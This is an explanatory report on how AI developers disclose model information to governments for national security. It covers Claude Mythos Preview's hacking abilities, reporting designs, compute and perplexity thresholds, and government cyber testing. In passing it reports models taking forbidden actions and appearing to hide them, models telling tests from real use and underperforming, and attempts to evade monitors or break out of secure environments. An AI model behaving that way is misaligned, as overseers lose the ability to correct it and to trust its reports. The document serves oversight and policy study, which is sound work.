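# Disclosure by AI developers to governments as a national security tool

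## What is a government trying to learn when it asks AI developers to disclose?

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) systems discloses to government when it gives officials, or experts they authorise, information that may be kept from the public. Governments seek this information mainly for national security. Some recent systems can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and some may help people make biological weapons. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about how well the systems can do these things. Officials can get the information from a written report, a conversation with company staff, a test they run themselves or an outside audit. The law requires some of this disclosure, and the rest is voluntary.

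Governments are most concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers make such a model by training it, a long calculation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers are good. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the largest training runs of mid-2025 at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

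A capability assessment tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with a weapon. The developer, a government or an outside expert may run it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or instead of public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly sold models when the developer uses them for sensitive work, such as helping to train their successors.

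### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it had decided not to make generally available. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

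The head start was short. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to have comparable systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, to follow a year to a year and a half later (Fortune, 2026). *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank IAPS, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar cyber capabilities by May. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but it used an index of general capability, which may not track hacking skill.

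Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests. By 29 March the company was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The press learned of the model only slightly later than officials did, since Fortune had already obtained an unpublished Anthropic post describing it. Clark later confirmed the briefings, telling an audience that "the government has to know about this stuff", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting to make sure that the banks knew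 of the risk and were preparing their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

The knowledge spread unevenly within the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, was reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was using it, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Yet the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had received a briefing but still had no access two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026).

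Britain could learn about Mythos Preview through its own government testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which received early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not conclude that the model could break into well-defended systems.

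Almost all of this depended on Anthropic's choices. On the first day of his second term, President Trump had revoked the federal order telling developers to test new models and share the results, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. The government's own measures came afterwards, first Executive Order 14409 on frontier models' cyber capabilities and then the export controls of June 2026, which were part of a dispute that took Anthropic's most powerful models offline, as Axios described in *They screwed us* (2026).

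### The information gap

US officials heard about Mythos Preview within about five weeks of its wide use inside its developer. Earlier, OpenAI had finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and had kept the abilities of its o1 model secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The paper adds that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so their staff have lost much of their lead over outsiders.

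That correction applies to models that companies release. Users report faults in these models, researchers probe them and journalists write about them. Kwon and Casper observe that a model kept inside the company produces none of these signals, and officials cannot work out for themselves that it exists, let alone what it can do. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors sit on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols before testing begins. CAISI's testing agreements with developers may not close this gap. Rosen and Covino think the agreements cover only models intended for release, in which case they would miss the most powerful ones.

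*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, at the extreme, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. The leaked Anthropic post suggests that this is unlikely with a large, closely watched company. But while a leak can tell officials that a model exists, it doesn't give them the test results they would need to act. The companies' own promises to inform governments are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because its policy relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

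Developers do not fully understand their own models, and no reporting duty can fix that. Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in its assessment of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed. Disclosure gives policymakers evidence sooner, but only evidence the developer already has.

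### What officials want to know

Most lists of what governments want to learn start with cyber capability, because officials can take concrete steps in response. An official who learns that a model can break into common software has to decide which systems to patch first and which operators to warn, as the Treasury did with the banks. UK AISI responded to its own findings by pressing organisations on basics such as installing security updates promptly, controlling access and keeping logs.

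For biological and chemical weapons, a government wants to learn whom a model helps and how much. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against two thresholds. The lower one concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns help with new weapons, potentially far more damaging than COVID-19, for teams that already have some expertise. Anthropic judged that the model could save even experts substantial time but did not reach the higher threshold, partly because no trial participant using the model produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Biodefence officials could use such a result to decide whether to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders or stock particular treatments.

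Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot stop or correct, for example by copying itself to outside computers. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic still recorded rare cases of the model taking forbidden actions and, more rarely, appearing to hide them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* sorts such findings into indicators that someone could monitor from one model to the next. Such indicators could help a government decide when to activate an emergency plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to set the triggers beforehand and rehearse the response.

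Officials also ask how well a developer guards its model weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft could badly weaken any government response. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to capable states and criminal groups. If the NSA knew which company had the weakest security, and where the weakness was, it could decide where to offer help detecting intruders. After a breach, defence planners would have to decide whether to assume that an adversary has the model.

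Training plans are useful mostly because they help a government time its testing. With notice of a large training run, a government testing body can have staff and secure computers ready when the model is finished. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, so the size of a run alone has become a weaker guide to capability.

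Charnock and colleagues would have developers report how long the models they use internally work without a human steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models. The answers would indicate how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) proposes a confidential quarterly survey of developers that includes internal models. The results would help officials allocate resources and judge how far the United States is ahead of its adversaries.

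The last group of questions concerns what happens once people are using a model. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets around the world, with the AI carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, according to Axios. A victim might have noticed the intrusion, but the developer was far better placed to see that an AI system was carrying it out. A government with that information can warn the remaining targets and change what its intelligence agencies look for. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defenders should not have to rely on one firm's voluntary disclosure to learn about attacks, and proposes legal protection for developers that report them. It also calls for a record of incidents outside security, such as faulty medical diagnoses. A health regulator could use that record to decide whether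 to stop hospitals from relying on a product.

### Telling the state and telling the public

Developers already publish a good deal. The system card for Mythos Preview, for example, is public and runs to more than 200 pages. Public disclosure lets independent researchers find mistakes and creates a record that people can check a company's later claims against. Officials who receive information in confidence lose some of that outside help.

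However, some facts are dangerous to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, Cyber Daily reported, and a public list would have helped attackers. For many of them, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. Publishing other details could hurt the developer or intensify a race between companies. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company disclosed it was shifting computing towards internal research, rivals might do the same, and that a description of safeguards could help someone evade them. They propose publishing summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details through secure channels.

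### From a written report to the weights

Governments can ask for this information in more or less intrusive ways.

| Form of disclosure | What officials get | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | The developer's own account of its models and plans | Some commercial secrecy |
| Interview | Answers to follow-up questions, and the doubts of individual staff | Control over how staff present the facts |
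| Black-box test | The model's outputs in response to the testers' own inputs | Early access, sometimes to a version without safeguards |
| White-box test on the developer's premises | A view of the model's internal workings, and the chance to retrain it experimentally | Design secrets, though the weights stay in the building |
| Handing over code or weights | The means to study or run the model independently | Sole control of its most valuable asset |

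An agency learns much less from hearing about a model than from using it. In April 2026, CISA had heard Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, while the NSA could try the model itself. Interviews take fewer resources than tests, and Wasil and colleagues recommend holding them regularly with employees of frontier companies, as nuclear and aviation authorities do in their own industries. They also recommend placing government auditors permanently inside the companies.

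Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers miss fewer dangerous capabilities when they can see a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. They also describe a middle option, grey-box access, in which testers see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Even those signals can let a tester work out the model's size and parts of its design. They expect that supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and remote tools that keep the weights out of testers' hands can contain most of the security risk from deeper access. Time also limits testers. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the most generous arrangements the paper considers last more than 20 working days.

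Handing over code or weights gives officials the most to examine, but it also creates a second copy that thieves could target. It does little to help officials find models they don't know about. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which company to investigate.

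## What should developers report, and what should trigger a report?

A structured report has fixed headings, a fixed recipient and a fixed trigger or date, so officials can compare models across companies and from year to year. Without that structure, each company chooses what to include, and officials cannot tell whether it left out a bad result or never ran the test. Designers of a reporting system must decide what the reports contain, who reads which parts, when they are due and which companies must file them.

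### Contents and recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) sets out an early and fairly complete design for reporting. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and the design accounts for developers' commercial concerns. It sorts information into three categories, which go to different readers.

| Category | What the developer reports | Examples for cyber risk | Recipients |
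|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods and computing, current and upcoming training runs, present and expected uses | Cloud providers and data centre locations; known flaws in the software used for training | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | New software flaws that the model found; thefts or leaks of model weights | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
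| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Encryption, access controls, how users reach the model | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

What each recipient should be told depends on how it would use the information. Officials who hear of an upcoming training run can prepare their testers, but a competitor could learn something from the same description about how to build the model. Competitors do benefit from hearing about dangers, because if one company finds that its model can write working malware, the others can check theirs. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that an incident report describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Independent experts, such as biosecurity specialists, would see the same safety information as the developers and advise officials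 on what to ask for.

Developers would receive information only if they contribute some, which gives them a reason to join. Agencies would also need to qualify by having the security to protect the information, the skill to understand it, the authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially. Because governments would have to build up this combination of qualities, the paper suggests sending cyber information to cyber agencies and biological information to biosecurity agencies, and disclosing some dangerous capabilities to only part of the government.

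The categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard that rivals are allowed to see and valuable know-how that must be kept from them. Sharing risk information with other companies can also create a national security problem. News that a model can find flaws in power-grid software would help attackers as well as rivals' safety teams, and the design is open to all frontier developers, presumably including those in an adversary's country. A security agency would probably want the government to receive every report first and then decide what to pass on.

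A duty to report test results may discourage testing, because a bad result can increase a company's legal exposure. Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding companies from liability that arises from their reports, as some environmental and financial rules do. A form with fixed headings also helps, because a company that ran no cyber tests has to leave that line blank, and an official can ask why.

### Forecasts, shutdown plans and safety cases

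Wasil and colleagues start from what the US government would need in an emergency. They want a dedicated unit that forecasts security-relevant capabilities and alerts national security advisers. The unit would need to know what capabilities a developer predicts for a model it has not yet trained, and what measures the developer has for shutting a model down. Kolt and colleagues' categories do not clearly cover either.

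One of their scenarios shows why the forecast matters. A company's existing model makes its research two to three times faster. The next model makes it about ten times faster, and tests suggest it may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure environment. Officials who first learn of this from the test results have very little time to respond. A forecast filed before training could give them months. Forecasts would also help officials judge the developer. If a company's models repeatedly do far better than it predicted, the company does not understand its own training well, and officials should discount its reassurances about the next model.

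A useful report on the shutdown plan would name the people who can order a halt, give the time a halt takes and the date of the last drill, and list any copies of the model running on other companies' computers. A developer cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download, so a shutdown plan for an open-weight model has to come before release.

Developers could report most of this as a list of facts or as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required safety cases. A list of test results would include Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at a simulated network attack, but leave the reader to work out what they mean. In a safety case for letting staff use the model, the developer would have to make a claim, such as "staff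 can use this model on our network without serious harm", and explain why it holds even though the model can sometimes break into networks. The developer might argue that the model runs on isolated machines, that monitors would catch an attempt to leave them and that engineers could halt it within minutes. Each step needs its own evidence. If the developer has never tested the monitors against a model that was trying to evade them, a reviewer can point to the exact step where the argument fails.

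Safety cases take longer to write than test results and much longer to review. A developer can also make a persuasive case by picking favourable evidence, because it writes the argument itself. Safety cases suit the few decisions where a mistake would be serious, mainly whether to use a model internally or release it. Test results in a standard format are enough for routine updates.

### When a report falls due

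Kolt and colleagues don't settle when developers should report. They ask whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold, and whether officials and other developers should get reports on the same schedule.

Periodic reports are the simplest option. A quarterly deadline makes it clear when a report is due, and a series of reports shows trends. But periodic reports can come too late. A report covering the first quarter of 2026 would have reached officials on 31 March at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview widely for five weeks.

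Reports at milestones avoid this delay, but what officials can learn depends on the milestone. Before training, a developer can report its plans, its forecast and how it secures its data centres, but it has no model to test. Before internal use, it has a model and the first test results. Officials would have learned about Mythos Preview from a report at this stage, before staff were using it widely. This is also the only one of these reports that would describe a working model the company never releases. The evidence is fullest before release, but by then the company's staff may have had the model for weeks or months.

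Milestones are hard to identify because developers keep improving a model after its initial training, and a company could present a much stronger version as a minor update. A rule could require a new report whenever a model's test scores rise by a set amount, as well as when it gets a new name.

Developers need to report some events as soon as they happen, without waiting for a set date or milestone. If a thief copies the weights, or a model gets around its restrictions, officials need a short notice within hours and a full account later. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, which often reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. However, these reports depend on the developer noticing the event and being willing to admit it. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which some employees are alarmed about a new model but do not know whom to contact. They recommend a government hotline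 whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, so that employees can give a warning without going through management.

A workable system would probably combine these triggers. Developers would submit the main report before internal use, shorter reports before training and before release, and a brief update every quarter. They would also report serious events immediately.

### Compute, capability and company size

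Most people who write AI rules have used training compute to decide which models count. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, engineers use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text)

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model with 300 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the 10^26 threshold in several laws. Officials can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the training run, without having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

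The threshold works only if large amounts of compute and dangerous capabilities go together. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed this, while companies were turning to methods such as having a model reason at length before it answers.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which drew on a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. That figure includes the training that follows pretraining, as the forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A company could therefore advance the frontier of AI several times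 in a year with models that a 10^26 threshold would miss.

Anthropic's very strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, though, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. If so, the threshold would have caught the models officials care about most and missed the tier just below. That tier can cause trouble too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed, so an official who relied on public estimates would have thought the rules covered models that were actually exempt.

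Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but also some that pose little risk. As training methods improve, capable models would eventually fall below it too.

A capability trigger ties the duty to report to the capabilities that worry officials. Developers already work this way internally. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies name dangerous capabilities in advance and then test for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. In the United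 States, Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold for cyber that officials set through a classified process.

If a model's capabilities trigger the duty to report, someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can test less thoroughly, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability. Capabilities also become clear only after training, which is too late for a report on training plans.

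Company size is the easiest trigger to check, because officials can use audited accounts. It also covers everything a company does, including models kept for its own staff, which avoids disputes about where one model ends and the next begins. California's SB 53 combines a revenue test with a compute threshold. Revenue is a poor measure of a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, and spending on AI research would be a better one. Neither measure would catch a small group that had stolen a powerful model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

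A system could use these triggers in sequence. Developers above a certain size or a low compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, would have to file a one-page report and run standard tests. If a model's results exceeded a set capability level, its developer would then have to submit the full report and a safety case. The compute threshold could be low without burdening developers much, because those with harmless models would only have to complete the first step.

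### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed another number. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the measure in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

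To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities q₁ to q_N:

perplexity = exp( −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) / N )

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

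OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

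Perplexity is attractive to governments because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing. A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute can fall below a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity does not change.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it measures only pretraining. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped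 GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. It cautions that the companies measured loss on different texts and that the capability scores came from different test set-ups.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

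Research on open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity still improve over time about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply directly to those companies, especially if a cap meant they could only improve their models at fixed perplexity.

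Perplexity also has a mathematical weakness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the measure does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 each time, so it gets all four right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 three times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong, yet its perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 1.27 because the formula rewards its confidence in the three answers it gets right.

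Comparing companies is harder still. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Testers can correct for differences in tokens by calculating scores per character instead of per token. They would still need a common text that no developer had trained on, and they cannot use OpenAI's internal code unless OpenAI shares it.

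Kaplan's objections to a limit apply less strongly to a reporting duty. A company that would distort its training to avoid having to stop might not do so just to avoid filing a report. The gap left by reinforcement learning remains, so perplexity alone should not determine which models are reported, but it could be quite useful as one item in a report. thezvi argues that the trend in scores within one family of models, which can be measured without a common text, matters most at first. A sudden drop would alert officials to an improvement in a company's pretraining before it showed up in any product. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research, with independent evaluators inside the companies. Those measures are closer to what officials want to know, but they take far more work to produce.

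### A one-page report on an invented model

Suppose a company called Larkfield AI has trained a model called Tern-3 and must report before its staff start using it. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | What an official could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cyber tests passed the reporting level. 600 staff get access in 14 days. | Whether to ask for a government test before that date |
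| Training compute | 7 × 10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning | Whether a 10^26 threshold still makes sense |
| Log-perplexity | 0.81 on Larkfield's own test text, against 0.82 for Tern-2 | Where to look for the source of the improvement, since pretraining barely changed |
| Cyber capability | Forecast: 40% of expert exercises. Result: 71%. | Whether to warn the agencies that protect banks and power plants |
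| Biological capability | 5 of 20 novices with the model finished a simulated task, and 4 of 20 without it | Whether to ask for a larger trial |
| Loss of control | Two attempts to get around a network restriction in 5,000 test tasks. Monitors caught both. | Whether to ask for the records of both attempts |
| Planned use | Software and AI research, for up to six hours without human direction. Experts review 30% of changes to training code. | Whether to press for more review |
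| Weight security | 45 staff can copy the weights. Last outside security test: eight months ago. | Whether to offer the company help from an intelligence agency |
| Shutdown | Any of three named officers can halt every copy. The last drill took 11 minutes. | Whom to call, and how quickly to expect a result |
| Safety case in brief | Tern-3 can break into weakly defended networks, so it runs on isolated machines under constant monitoring. | Which part of the argument to test first |

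The cyber line needs the quickest response. Tern-3 did far better than Larkfield predicted, so the company's other forecasts deserve less trust as well. An official at CAISI could ask to test the model during the 14 days and meanwhile, without naming the company, advise CISA to have operators speed up their security updates. The biological result calls for patience, because a difference of one novice in 20 could easily be chance. The safety case depends on the monitors, and two catches are weak evidence that they would catch every attempt. The official should ask whether anyone has deliberately tried to get past them.

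The page contains no source code, weights or training recipe (the choice of data, the design of the rewards and the order of the training steps). Officials can make every decision in the right-hand column without them. Leaving them out also limits the damage if the page leaks, although it would still help a thief to know that 45 people can copy the weights. Kolt and colleagues would give the government considerably more, including the model's architecture and training objectives. Officials could request those later if a particular result made them necessary.

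The official cannot check the 71% figure from this page. Testers often get much better results from a model when they give it better tools or more time. If Larkfield's engineers gave it neither, Tern-3 may be considerably more dangerous than the report indicates, and the official could not tell from the page.

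## Can officials judge what a model can do without seeing its code?

An official who doubts a figure in a developer's report can ask for access to the model and repeat the test without seeing its source code or weights. Source code is the text that engineers write to train and run a model, but the model's abilities come from its weights, which nobody can read like a program. An official who had studied all of a company's code would still have to run the model to learn whether it can break into a network.

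### How an assessment runs

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the testing method the institute had developed by October 2024. Testers start by tracing a path from the model to a particular harm and asking what currently stops a particular attacker. A criminal gang, for instance, may be able to buy stolen passwords but not find new flaws in software. Governments have an advantage here because they hold secret information about real attackers. Ideally, testers also decide beforehand which result would cross a threshold, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the score.

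Next they build tasks that stand in for the difficult step. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI grades its short cyber tasks by who could do them, from a data analyst who knows little about security to an expert. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, in which the model has to carry out dozens of connected steps. Some threats are too dangerous to test realistically. Testers can't have a model help make a real pathogen, for example, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills and check with specialists that it is a fair substitute.

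UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions but lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch off other safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Users often find ways around safeguards, and a thief with the weights could remove them, so officials need to know what the model can do without them. Testing the public version as well shows how much the safeguards help. The institute also wants developers' own test results, regular conversations with their engineers and a promise not to log its tests, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

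Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, let it make several attempts and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. They may also fine-tune it, giving it extra training on similar tasks. Such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers who skip this work may in effect be examining a much weaker model. They can also overestimate a model by tuning their methods on the same tasks they use to score it, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

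Scoring is easy when the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and human experts check a sample of the marks. Partial credit shows how close a model has come to succeeding. A model that regularly gets halfway through an attack deserves more attention than one that fails at the first step.

Finally, the testers compare the score with the threshold, the scores of earlier models or the scores of people doing the same task. Comparisons with people are expensive, and small choices, such as whether participants may search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard, affect the results.

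All this has to be done before release. UK AISI planned three levels of testing. The first is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. If these show a worrying jump in ability, one to two weeks of partly manual work follow, and then, if necessary, several weeks of work with outside experts or human trials. To save time, the institute designs the experiments and drafts the report before it receives the model. The first level is the weak point, because a model that does badly there for reasons other than lack of ability may never be tested further.

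CAISI similarly divides its work between automated tests of general ability and cyber, chemical and biological assessments, on which it coordinates with other agencies, according to a March presentation by its parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). The methods are new, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

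### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step attack in April 2026, the institute needed a harder test. That attack ran on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Its successor, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no route planted for attackers. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems of accounts and permissions for the offices, the network's managers and the research group. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

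UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models obtained the scrambled form of a research administrator's password in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The scrambled password is enough to take over the research group's computers. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the network's Windows systems, and the testers gave it the goal and no further help.

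| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the systems, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

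Several conditions made the attack easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

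Zorz adds that the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. A cloud provider's security team would probably have made an attack harder, and a forgotten server would probably have made it easier. Better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could also have improved the models' results.

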